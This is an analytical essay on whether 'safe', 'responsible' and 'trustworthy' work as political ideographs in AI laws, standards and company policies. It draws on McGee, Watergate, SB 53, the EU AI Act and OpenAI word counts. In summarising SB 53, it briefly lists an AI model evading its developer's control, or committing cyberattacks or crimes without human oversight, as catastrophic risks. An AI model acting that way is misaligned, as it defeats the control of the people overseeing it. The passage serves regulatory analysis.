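# "Safe", "responsible" and "trustworthy" as ideographs in AI company and government texts

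## What is an ideograph, and how can one be recognised?

In rhetorical criticism, the academic study of how speech and writing persuade, an ideograph is an everyday political word that names a goal a community shares but has never precisely defined. Common examples are "liberty", "equality" and "the rule of law". Hardly anyone in a democracy opposes liberty, and people who agree on little else can all claim to act in its name. The American rhetorician Michael Calvin McGee introduced the term in his 1980 article "The 'Ideograph': A Link Between Rhetoric and Ideology". He took the name from writing systems, where an ideograph is a character that stands for an idea. Critics often print such words in angle brackets, as ‹liberty›, to show that they mean the political word and not the philosopher's concept.

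"Safe", "responsible" and "trustworthy" look like possible ideographs in public talk about artificial intelligence. They appear in the names of company policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the title of a 2023 United States executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and in the stated purpose of the European Union's AI Act. Whether they are ideographs depends on McGee's definition, which requires much more than vagueness.

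### McGee's definition

Andrychowski (2020) reprints the full definition in *„Ideografy” w polskich realiach?*, the first account of the theory in Polish. According to the first part of the definition, an ideograph is an "ordinary language term found in political discourse". A word that only lawyers or engineers use does not qualify, because the public has no feelings about it.

An ideograph stands for "collective commitment to a particular but equivocal and ill-defined normative goal". A normative goal is one that people think they ought to pursue. Members of the community share the goal and believe they know what it is, but they have never settled what would count as reaching it.

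A word is an ideograph only if it also "warrants the use of power", in McGee's phrase, and excuses conduct that people might otherwise find "eccentric or antisocial". Conscription, for example, can seem more acceptable when a government says it is taking young men from their homes to defend liberty. *Rhetoric and Ideology*, a chapter in an American university textbook, quotes McGee's description of such words as "guides, warrants, reasons, or excuses for behavior and belief".

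Finally, people learn an ideograph's meaning within a community, by hearing which uses their neighbours accept; a dictionary helps little. In Andrychowski's example, "liberty" includes gun ownership in Texas but not in Poland. People learn these meanings so thoroughly that they respond without reflection. The University of Texas' *Ideographs*, a page for a rhetoric course, describes such words as securing a case without making it. The listener hears "liberty" and supplies the missing argument.

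McGee developed the theory to resolve a disagreement between followers of the critic Kenneth Burke, who thought that people join a community's shared values freely, and Marxists, who thought that rulers impose those values and that the freedom to choose them is an illusion. McGee thought each side was half right. Rulers do govern through these words, but they learned them in the same way as everyone else and are limited by what audiences will accept. Calling "safe" an ideograph is therefore not an accusation that a company is lying. Its executives may mean what they say, and evidence of their sincerity or cynicism would not determine whether the word is an ideograph.

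### Nixon and "confidentiality"

McGee's example comes from the Watergate affair. In the summer of 1973 a Senate committee was investigating a burglary at the Democratic Party's headquarters and the efforts of White House staff to cover it up. The committee learned that President Richard Nixon had recorded his conversations. Both the committee and the special prosecutor asked for the tapes, and Nixon refused to hand them over.

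He gave his reasons on 15 August, in a written statement and then on television. In *Statement About the Watergate Investigations*, Nixon (1973) first set aside the legal doctrines on which his refusal rested. He called "separation of powers" and "executive privilege" "lawyers' terms" and said he would give "the common sense of the matter" instead. He replaced "executive privilege", a doctrine that a court has to apply with its conditions and exceptions, with "confidentiality", a word that any listener already approves of.

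Nixon then extended "confidentiality" in stages. He said that members of Congress must be able to talk in confidence with their assistants, and judges with their law clerks, and that the law protects what passes between lawyer and client, priest and penitent, and husband and wife. Most people would have accepted all of these examples. He then applied the same word to his own recordings, saying that if he released them, "the confidentiality of the Office of the President would always be suspect". He was now using it to defend his refusal to give investigators possible evidence of crimes among his own staff. The comparison also left out the legal limits on these protections. A client who consults a lawyer in order to commit a crime, for instance, loses the protection. Nixon anticipated the objection that conversations about illegal acts are not official business. He answered that it "misses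 the point entirely" because, he said, he had been trying to uncover the acts.

The written statement answered the Senate hearings, but the larger television audience mattered more. That evening, in *Public Affairs; President Richard M. Nixon Watergate Speech*, Nixon told viewers that "a much more important principle" was at stake than anything the tapes might prove. People took up the phrase to describe the dispute. NPACT's *The President and the Courts* (1973), a television programme on the legal case, opened with a recording of the claim that a subpoena would irreparably damage "the principle of confidentiality".

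The opposing principle was "the rule of law", the idea that the law binds the powerful and the ordinary citizen alike. The two principles do not conflict in the abstract, and most people hold both. They conflicted here because Nixon needed the other principle to shield him from the rule of law. The phrase "rule of law" came from his opponents and does not appear in his written statement. In *Political Discourse*, a study of the impeachment debates in the House Judiciary Committee, LaRue (2010) found that the members organised their discussion mostly around this concept. LaRue criticises them for doing so because it let them sidestep larger questions about government.

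On Andrychowski's account, McGee counted this stretch as a use that the people would not tolerate. Nixon came close to agreeing in an April 1974 address, kept by the Miller Center, when he said that his effort to protect the tapes had "caused increased suspicions of the President". The Supreme Court then ordered him to hand them over, and he resigned soon afterwards. The justices wrote, in a passage reprinted in Shmoop's *U.S. v. Nixon*, that a "generalized interest in confidentiality" had to yield to a specific need for evidence in a criminal trial. *Maintaining Institutional Power and Constitutional Principles* (Medsker and McDorman, 2004) describes the Court as balancing the maxim that "no man is above the law" against the president's standing as first among equals.

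The ruling is weak evidence about the public, because the judges were applying a legal test, not reporting how the word sounded to them. An audience can also reject a particular speaker's use of a goal as an excuse while still valuing the goal. The University of Texas page still lists "principle of confidentiality" among the positive ideographs of American culture, next to "privacy" and "public trust".

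### One word through time, many words at one time

McGee asked critics to study each ideograph in two ways. A diachronic analysis traces one word through its history and collects the uses that a community accepted or rejected. The accepted uses work much like legal precedents, because later speakers appeal to them and listeners judge new uses by them. A synchronic analysis examines how the word supports or conflicts with other ideographs in use at a single moment.

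Celeste Condit and John Lucaites did this for "equality" in *Crafting Equality* (1993), a history of the word in American public argument. "Equality" can mean that everyone has the same opportunities or that everyone has a similar share of a society's resources. Condit and Lucaites found that the first meaning has been more common in American history, and that Americans have argued about equality mainly as a matter of race since slavery ended in 1865. The Supreme Court appealed to equality both when it allowed racial segregation and when it later ruled against it. In 1896 it let Louisiana separate railway passengers by race, an arrangement that became known as "separate but equal". In 1954 it held that separate schools were "inherently unequal".

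A synchronic reading compares "equality" with other ideographs in use at the same time. It may conflict with "liberty" or "property", and the conflict can change what each word covers. McGee's example, which Andrychowski retells, is a law of the late 1960s that barred American landlords from refusing tenants because of their race. Owners had been able to cite "property" to justify choosing whichever tenants they liked. After the law, "property" no longer covered such refusals, and Black tenants could cite a "right to live". Unlike the conflict in Nixon's case, this one changed the vocabulary permanently.

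A critic needs to study both a word's history and the conflict surrounding its use. Without the history, there is no baseline, so any use that looks odd can pass for a stretch of the word's meaning. A critic who ignores the conflict can mistake ordinary drift for manipulation. All words change in meaning, but a change matters for McGee's theory only if it let somebody do something.

### Why there is no mechanical test

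Since 1980, critics have applied the method to more and more kinds of things. Fox (2025), in *Refining McGee's Ideograph*, reviews 45 years of this work and says rhetoricians have "casuistically stretched" the method, Burke's phrase for extending an old principle to new cases while professing loyalty to it. Fox sorts the extensions into four types: contemporary, personified, visual and localized ideographs. Critics have stretched the method so far that they have treated the photograph of marines raising a flag on Iwo Jima, and the cigarette in the debate over second-hand smoke, as visual ideographs.

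This looseness both helps and harms an inquiry into AI vocabulary. If an ideograph can belong to a community smaller than a nation, a word might work as one among AI researchers and officials before the wider public has any view of it. But if analysts can use the method to find an ideograph in a cigarette, they risk finding one everywhere, which would make the label uninformative.

Whether a word is an ideograph depends on how people use it and how others respond, so a word count or checklist of features cannot settle the question. "Safe" is a technical term on a crane's load plate, next to a figure in tonnes, but it may be an ideograph when a speaker asks voters to support a new police power. McGee also held that truth and falsity are the wrong measures. A critic asks what significance a use has, given earlier uses, and an audience may accept the word in one situation but reject it in another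 that looks similar.

Andrychowski's own case shows how much judgement this takes. He traced the word "family" through the election programmes of Law and Justice, a Polish conservative party, from 2001 to 2019. The early programmes described the family by its function in society. From the 2015 election programme onwards, the party tied the word to a lasting union of a man and a woman with children, and said that "gender ideology" threatened it. Andrychowski concludes that "family" had no consistent meaning in these texts and served to justify controversial decisions. Although he does not dwell on it, his evidence also suggests that the word remained just as useful to the party as its meaning became more exact, because the narrower meaning excluded the people the party was campaigning against. A definition can itself serve a political purpose, so a word that a text defines may still be an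 ideograph.

### Do company policies and statutes count?

An obvious objection to applying these ideas to AI is that McGee wrote about the language in which a people governs itself, whereas company policies and statutes are drafted by committees, checked word by word by lawyers, and read by hardly any citizens. McGee also held that nobody invents an ideograph because it is already in the language when a community takes it up, but "responsible scaling" can be traced to a particular author and date.

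The coined phrase is new, but the word "responsible" is not, and somebody presumably chose it for the approval it carries. McGee also looked beyond speeches. He defined ideology in practice as "a political language, preserved in rhetorical documents", that can dictate decisions and control what the public believes and does. Committees also write party programmes, and Andrychowski reads them with a method that is recognisably McGee's. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes executives who tied "safety" to catastrophic risks while turning attention away from nearer concerns such as lost jobs. If that is right, the company's use of the word affects which dangers lawmakers and the public think about, which is political work even when a company does it.

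The objection does narrow the material, though. A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer publishes which risks it tests its models for and what it will do at given levels of risk. A statute has a title and often a statement of reasons, which in EU law takes the form of introductory paragraphs called recitals, but only its operative provisions create duties, powers or penalties. Some passages in both kinds of text are written for specialists and use "safe" much as the crane's load plate does. McGee's theory bears on the passages in which a company or government asks outsiders for approval, trust or permission to go ahead.

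Searches of preprints as of December 2026 found no ideographic study of "safe", "responsible" or "trustworthy" in AI texts. There may be one in rhetoric journals, whose authors post fewer preprints. The nearest studies use other methods, chiefly critical discourse analysis, which examines how the wording of a text supports the position of whoever issued it. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) applies this method to texts by AI executives and investors. It finds that they often acknowledge risk but never stop there; in one text, the acknowledgement leads to a business case in which "responsible" companies can still win. This is close to what McGee studied, but the paper does not establish which acts the word "responsible" licensed or whether anyone accepted it.

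### Four tests

McGee's definition can be turned into four questions to ask of each word. To fail a test, here, is to behave unlike an ideograph.

1. Definition. Do the texts leave the word undefined at the point where something turns on it? A woolly preamble proves nothing if the rule on releasing a model is exact. The word fails if an operative provision, or a developer's release rule, defines it so closely that a friendly reader and a hostile one would reach the same verdict on the same model.

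2. Justification. Do speakers offer the word as a reason for an act that others might resist? The act could be releasing a product, withholding one, or opposing a law. The word fails if it only decorates, so that a reader could strike it out and the case for the act would stand exactly as before.

3. Movement. Does the meaning shift when the speaker's needs shift? Different meanings in different mouths are not enough, since people disagree about most words. The word fails if speakers hold to one meaning when it costs them, for example by calling their own product unsafe and keeping it off the market. It also fails if its meaning changes only when new evidence about the risks comes in.

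4. Acceptance. Does the audience treat the word as naming a goal that it shares? The word fails if people hear it as advertising, or if a company's critics throw it out instead of claiming it for themselves.

A word must pass all four tests to count as an ideograph in McGee's full sense. If speakers justify their acts by a word with a firm definition, they are appealing to an ordinary standard, as a driver does who points to the speed limit. If a word is vague, useful and mobile but does not move its audience, it is a failed slogan. Vagueness alone shows very little, since "reasonable" is vague and courts have worked with it for centuries. Several rival theories also predict that a useful political word will stay vague, among them Ernesto Laclau's "empty signifier" and the "strategic polysemy" that *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) describes, so most of the evidence has to come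 from the other three tests.

Acceptance is the hardest of these to establish, because the evidence lies outside the texts. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a close reading of essays from AI companies, concedes that its method "does not establish how those texts are received". Surveys and experiments can help, as can observing how opponents use the word. In the American abortion debate, as the University of Texas page recounts, both camps claimed "life", one for the fetus and the other for the woman, and neither could give up the word. A similar dispute over who is entitled to call themselves "safe" would be good evidence that the goal is shared. It would not show whose use of the word had been accepted, or by whom, since an AI developer addresses customers, investors, regulators and its own staff at once, and one group may accept a use that another finds absurd.

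## Do laws and official standards define "safe", "responsible" and "trustworthy"?

None of five legal texts on AI defines "safe", "responsible" or "trustworthy". The five make a fair sample: the European Union's AI Act, state laws in California, New York and Texas, and a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. They define other terms, and nearly all of the duties they impose depend on those terms. Some of the definitions even specify a number of casualties. Legislators usually define their terms because companies that face fines want to know exactly what a law covers, so an ideograph should be hard to sustain in a statute.

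### Titles and purposes

The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), or Executive Order 14110, has "safe" and "trustworthy" in its title and "responsible" in its statement of purpose. Its third section defines 33 terms, including "omics" and "self-healing network", but none of these three words. The order comes closest to an explanation in its list of principles, where AI "must be safe and secure". To meet this goal, agencies must test systems before use, monitor them afterwards and help people recognise AI-made content. The principle does not specify when a system would count as safe.

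The order uses "responsible" even more broadly. One principle lists attracting foreign talent and stopping unlawful collusion under "responsible innovation". Another states that responsible development requires support for American workers, including through collective bargaining.

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, lists advancing "the responsible development and use" of AI among its purposes. It also sets up a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies may test AI systems without a licence for up to 36 months while the state waives certain laws. One aim of the sandbox is to "encourage responsible deployment". The Act therefore links "responsible" to relief from licensing, whereas the federal order linked it to the bargaining power of workers. Neither text defines the word in a way that would rule out the other's usage.

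The EU's AI Act has none of the three words in its title, but Article 1 gives its purpose as promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 3, as adopted in 2024, defines 68 terms, but not "trustworthy". Recital 27 refers to guidelines that an expert group wrote in 2019 and describes their principles as non-binding. Recital 138 mentions "responsible innovation" without explaining it. The Digital Omnibus amended the Act in July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

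California is the exception. An earlier bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, had "safe" in its title, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has none of the three words in its title. The two bills differed in much besides their names, so they are weak evidence about whether "safe" helps a bill to pass. The legislators still used words that everyone approves of in SB 53, whose opening findings twice mention "public trust", a term on the University of Texas page's list of ideographs.

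### What the duties rest on

SB 53 uses a precise legal term where it might have used "safe". The law applies to "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later rounds of training. It places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, was more than $500 million in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that about five to eight companies qualify.

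These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
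- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Under the law, a model poses a catastrophic risk if it could foreseeably help someone release a nerve agent in a crowded station and 60 people might be seriously hurt. It would not if the likely toll were 40 people and $200 million in damage. If a chatbot's conversations contributed to several hundred suicides over a year, most people would call the chatbot unsafe, but the law would not treat this as a catastrophic risk, because the deaths would not arise from a single incident and encouraging suicide is not on the law's list of conduct. A collapse in the developer's share price would not count either, because the law excludes losses in the value of equity.

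This definition is far more exact than "safe", although "foreseeable" and "material" leave room for argument, as "reasonable" does in many older laws. It determines which risks a company must write about, but SB 53 does not ban releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. A large developer chooses its own thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities and must describe them. It must also consider before release whether its precautions are adequate, publish summaries of its assessments, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that breaks its own plan faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

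A friendly reader and a hostile one could therefore agree that a model poses a catastrophic risk and still disagree about whether it is safe enough to release. The statute does not define "safe" in a way that would settle this. However, no penalty in the law depends on the word, so its vagueness has less effect there than it might in a speech.

Texas avoids the question in another way, by prohibiting particular acts. Under the Texas Act, nobody may develop or deploy an AI system in a manner that intentionally aims to encourage suicide or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. The Act also prohibits doing so with the "sole intent" of impairing a person's constitutional rights. Although the Act has "responsible" in its name, a company could be careless without breaking these prohibitions, because they depend on intent. A discriminatory effect is not enough by itself to prove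 intent. Even a company that has broken the law gets 60 days to correct the problem before the attorney general can sue.

### When the name and the definition part company

New York legislators kept the RAISE Act's name but replaced nearly all of its contents. The version they passed in June 2025 concerned "critical harm", which the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* describes as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. It also barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect in January 2027.

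The final text, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the 2025 article and copies California's definition of "catastrophic risk" almost word for word, including its threshold of more than 50 people. The requirements for releasing a model now concern transparency, and the earlier bar on release is gone. None of the ten section headings mentions education. In the duties and penalties, "responsible" has its everyday meaning. A company must name a contact who is "responsible for receiving inquiries", and it may argue in court that somebody else is responsible for a harm.

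The figure of 50 was the product of bargaining. A California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 gave the threshold as more than 100 people, and a later Assembly analysis gave it as more than 50. Anyone can see when legislators halve a number, but it would be much harder to tell whether they had changed what they meant by "responsible".

President Trump did the reverse of what New York did when he ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) calls the change a rebranding. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the order did not change the legal definition. An ordinary spreadsheet tool that counted as AI before the order would now be called "super intelligence",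 even if it worked exactly as before.

On the same day, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord's official title does not contain "safe", "responsible" or "trustworthy". Journalists added "safety" in their headlines, which suggests that they took safety to be the accord's purpose.

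The two-page text is fairly concrete about procedure. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that models do not break into computer systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check these controls, and a board committee should oversee the whole arrangement. Mascellino reports no definition of "safe", "responsible" or "trustworthy", but does report that the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for "safety". The news report may have left out a definition, but a document that leaves the standards for later meetings is unlikely to contain one.

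The accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Where undefined words reach the duties

Laws and official standards mostly use "safe", "responsible" and "trustworthy" in titles and statements of purpose, and use defined terms to set out duties, but there are exceptions, some of them important.

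SB 53 sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing service. The consortium "shall develop a framework" that advances AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The law defines none of these adjectives, although the provision is operative. The consortium must at least foster research that benefits the public and widen access to computing power. Neither task has much to do with preventing harm, so "safe" here expresses approval of a programme of public investment. This matters little in practice, because the section takes effect only if the state funds it.

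The rules on secrecy are a more serious exception. SB 53 lets a developer black out parts of the documents it must publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or "public safety". New York has the same rule. Neither law defines "public safety", so a company can cite safety as its reason for withholding information about the safety of its products. The reason may be a good one, for example when a document describes how to get around a safeguard. The company must also explain the redaction as far as it can and keep the full text for five years. Still, these rules come closer than anything else in the statutes to McGee's idea of a word that excuses conduct people might otherwise object to.

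Executive Order 14110 gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, 270 days to write guidelines for "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI systems". The order did not define that phrase, so in effect it left NIST to work out the meaning. It also required companies to report on their most powerful models under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence. The order helped to justify this use of the Act by presenting the requirement as a way to ensure "safe, reliable, and effective AI". Which companies had to report depended on a defined term, "dual-use foundation model", and a threshold of 10^26 operations. California and New York later adopted the same threshold.

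Purpose clauses can also indirectly affect how judges interpret legal duties. The Texas Act directs that its provisions "shall be broadly construed" to promote its purposes, so a judge who is unsure how far a duty extends may have to decide what "responsible development" requires. European judges use recitals in a similar way when an article is unclear.

| Text | Where the three words appear | Does it define them? | What the main duties rest on |
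|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Trustworthy" in the purpose clause, the recitals and an article on voluntary codes of conduct; "responsible innovation" in a recital | No, though it defines "safety component" and "serious incident" | Prohibited practices, "high-risk" systems, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| SB 53 (California) | "Safe" in the CalCompute section; none in the title | No, though it defines "critical safety incident" | "Catastrophic risk", "frontier model", "large frontier developer" |
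| RAISE Act (New York) | "Responsible" in the title | No, though it defines "critical safety incident" | The same terms as in California |
| Texas Act | "Responsible" in the title, purposes and sandbox aims; "safe" in the sandbox aims | No | Listed acts, most of which require intent |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | "Safe" and "trustworthy" in the title; "safe" and "responsible" in the purposes and principles; "safe" and "trustworthy" in instructions to agencies | No, though it defines 33 other terms | "Dual-use foundation model", 10^26 operations |

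Defined terms can also be inconsistent. SB 53, for example, defines "critical safety incident" in two ways. For reporting to the state, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) counts only if it leads to death or injury. In the chapter that protects whistleblowers, theft that leads to property damage also counts. This discrepancy is easy to find because both definitions are written in the law.

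### The definitions that do exist

Official definitions exist outside these laws, mainly in voluntary standards. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) takes its definition of "safe" from an international technical specification. By that definition, an AI system is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not lead to a state in which "human life, health, property, or the environment is endangered".

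This is a reasonable definition for engineers, but it covers safety only "under defined conditions". A crane's maker can specify the weight, the wind and the angle of the arm, but nobody has a complete list of conditions for a general-purpose chatbot, which the same person may use for a tax return in the morning and for questions about chest pains in the afternoon. The framework also recommends that developers show that a system is safe and that its remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance", but it leaves each organisation to set that tolerance. Two companies could therefore follow the framework correctly, get the same results from testing the same model, and reach opposite conclusions.

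NIST treats "safe" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, along with others such as being secure, transparent, fair and protective of privacy. It adds that "responsible" design, development and deployment make a system's operation safer. So "trustworthy" depends partly on "safe", which depends partly on "responsible". NIST's framework describes the core concepts of "responsible" AI as human centricity, social responsibility and sustainability, so the description partly repeats the term.

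Voluntary standards can acquire legal force. Under the Texas Act, a company can escape liability for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. NIST wrote that guidance to comply with Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force. Because the statute refers to the "most recent version" of that guidance, a federal agency can change the terms of the defence without a vote by the Texas legislature.

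The main European definition of trustworthy AI comes from the 52-member High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the European Commission appointed. Its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The group derived seven requirements from this: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The guidelines also include a list of questions that developers can use to check their own systems.

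A developer who works through the questions will learn things about its product, so the list is much more than a slogan. But the guidelines set no pass mark, and they acknowledge that the requirements can conflict, as when a more accurate system is harder to explain. They ask developers to weigh such conflicts and record their reasons. Some critics call the phrase an "empty signifier", Ernesto Laclau's term for a word left open so that groups with different demands can unite behind it. That description fits the way politicians use the two words on their own, but it is too harsh on the list.

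The United Nations General Assembly came closest to defining one abstract word by others in resolution 78/265, which it adopted without a vote in March 2024. The preamble describes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems as human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, respectful of human rights and international law, privacy-preserving, oriented towards sustainable development, and responsible. A government using this list to judge whether its AI is trustworthy would have to decide whether it is ethical and responsible, and the resolution gives no criteria for either.

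A few items on the list have more content than the others. International law consists of actual rules, and engineers can test whether a system leaks private data. But the most definite part of the explanation is that the resolution covers only the "non-military domain", so a state could fully support it without having to ask whether its autonomous weapons were safe. As in the Polish party programmes that Andrychowski studied, the exact part of the meaning is who or what it leaves out.

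### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher on the European expert group, thought "trustworthy AI" had a deeper problem than vagueness. In *Ethics Washing Made in Europe*, a newspaper article published as the guidelines came out in April 2019, he called the idea conceptual nonsense because "Machines are not trustworthy; only humans can be trustworthy". He argued that a robust AI system would only help a dishonest company or government behave badly more effectively. He described the story of trustworthy AI as a marketing narrative that industry had invented.

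He relies on a distinction that philosophers have long drawn. Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trusting is more than relying. We are disappointed when a shelf collapses, but we feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise. Betrayal makes sense only when someone could have shown us goodwill and failed to. On this view, an AI system can be reliable or unreliable, like the shelf, but calling it trustworthy credits it with commitments it does not have.

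Metzinger also complained about the drafting. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. He reported that industry members objected to the term and that the final text listed "critical concerns" instead. This is the account of one participant who lost the argument, but the change of wording is visible in the published document. He still considered the guidelines the best in the world at the time.

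The expert group had anticipated the objection that "trustworthy AI" is conceptual nonsense. In the glossary of its guidelines, it concedes that people don't usually ascribe trust to machines. The group wanted people to be able to trust everyone involved in making and running a system, and the processes they follow, as well as the system itself. That is a fair answer, but few people will read the glossary, and someone who sees "trustworthy AI" on a website will naturally take "trustworthy" to describe the AI.

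*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Alon Jacovi and colleagues, treats trust as a belief that a system will keep a particular "contract", such as a certain level of accuracy on a certain task. A system is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it is able to keep it, and it doesn't need goodwill. Under this definition, "trustworthy" is incomplete by itself, like "taller than". Writers would always have to add what the system can be trusted to do, and titles and purpose clauses never include this.

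Ori Freiman accepts much of Metzinger's case in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022). He warns that if people attribute trustworthiness to machines, they may also attribute responsibility to things that nobody can hold responsible. But he doubts that scholars can persuade anyone to switch to "reliable AI", because "trustworthy AI" is too well established. He would rather scholars studied who gains power from the public's trust and why some people withhold it.

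"Trustworthy" can still be an ideograph, since a community can rally behind a category mistake. Metzinger's worry about responsibility is more important here, and the operative provisions are consistent with his position. The EU imposes duties on "providers" and "deployers", Texas on a "person", and California on a "developer". No legislature has imposed a duty on a model. The confusion he describes appears in the titles and purpose clauses, which apply the adjective to the technology and don't mention the company.

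### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, then researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, criticise the EU's use of "trustworthy". They argue that the EU came to treat an AI system as trustworthy if its risks were acceptable. Experts and officials can judge whether a product's risks are acceptable, but trust is an attitude of the people who have to live with the product, and it depends on much else, including their past experience of the institution that uses it.

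To support this, they reviewed earlier research on trust in institutions and on AI in the public sector. They concluded that the EU had adopted a simplistic idea of trust and was overstating what its regulation could do. Citizens might distrust a system that met every legal requirement, because they distrusted the welfare office running it. They might also trust a system more than it deserved because it carried an official mark of conformity.

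The EU could reply that a legislature cannot order people to trust anything, so it is sensible to focus on ensuring that products merit trust and let the public decide whether to trust them. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt were also working from the Commission's draft, and the final Act gives affected people more of a voice, including a right to complain to a regulator and, for some high-risk systems, a right to an explanation of a decision.

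The final text kept the central equation, though. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce its risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The Act does not define "acceptable", and the article leaves that judgement initially to the provider, the company that wants to sell the system. For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as hiring and education, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself.

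## What do AI developers say the words mean?

The biggest AI developers have published documents on how they judge the risks of their own models. They use "safe", "responsible" and "trustworthy" freely in public, but in these documents they mostly define other things.

### Counting the words at OpenAI

For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Melissa Wilfley, Mengting Ai and Madelyn Rose Sanfilippo of the University of Illinois collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 research publications that mention ethics. The texts run from December 2015 to July 2025. The researchers sorted related words into 75 concepts, treating "safe", "safety" and "safely" as one, and counted how often each concept appeared in each year. They also read by hand the articles that mentioned ethics or carried a safety tag. The website counts include these:

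| Concept | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Trustworthy | 5 | 3 | 32 | 51 | 24 |
| Responsible | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

In 2024 OpenAI's website used "safe" almost a hundred times as often as "ethics". Only 16 of the 424 web articles (4 per cent) contained any form of "ethics", and the one that used it most announced a new compliance officer whose old job title at Uber included the word. OpenAI's researchers used it more often, in 31 of the 180 publications in the study (17 per cent). OpenAI therefore seems to choose its vocabulary partly by audience and to prefer "safe" for the general public.

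The table gives raw totals, so some of the rise after 2022 may only reflect OpenAI publishing more. Counts can also mislead because they don't distinguish between meanings. "Policy" peaked at 143 mentions in 2017 because of its technical use, not a sudden interest in government. In reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error, a "policy" is the rule by which a program chooses its next action. Similarly, the 2019 figure for "safe" is affected by the release that year of Safety Gym, a set of OpenAI test environments. A count also gives the name of a committee the same weight as a claim that a product is safe. Counts can show which words a company favours and when its preference changed, but finding out what the company means by them requires reading the documents in which it sets its own rules.

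### What four company documents define

| Document | Does it define any of the three words? | What it defines instead | Where the undefined words appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | No | Four capability thresholds; "highly capable" models; "significantly redacted" reports | Title and introduction, and a few commitments |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | No | "Severe harm"; three categories of capability; High and Critical thresholds | Mainly the introduction |
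| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | No, though it explains "safety case" | Critical Capability Levels | Title, and the release rule by way of "safety case" |
| Microsoft, Responsible AI Standard, version 2 (June 2022) | No | Seventeen goals under six principles | Title, and a goal on performing "reliably and safely" |

Some of the definitions are very exact. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model meets it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a gain of about that size in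 one year would count as double the pace. Anthropic calls models that cross this threshold "highly capable", giving an everyday phrase a technical meaning.

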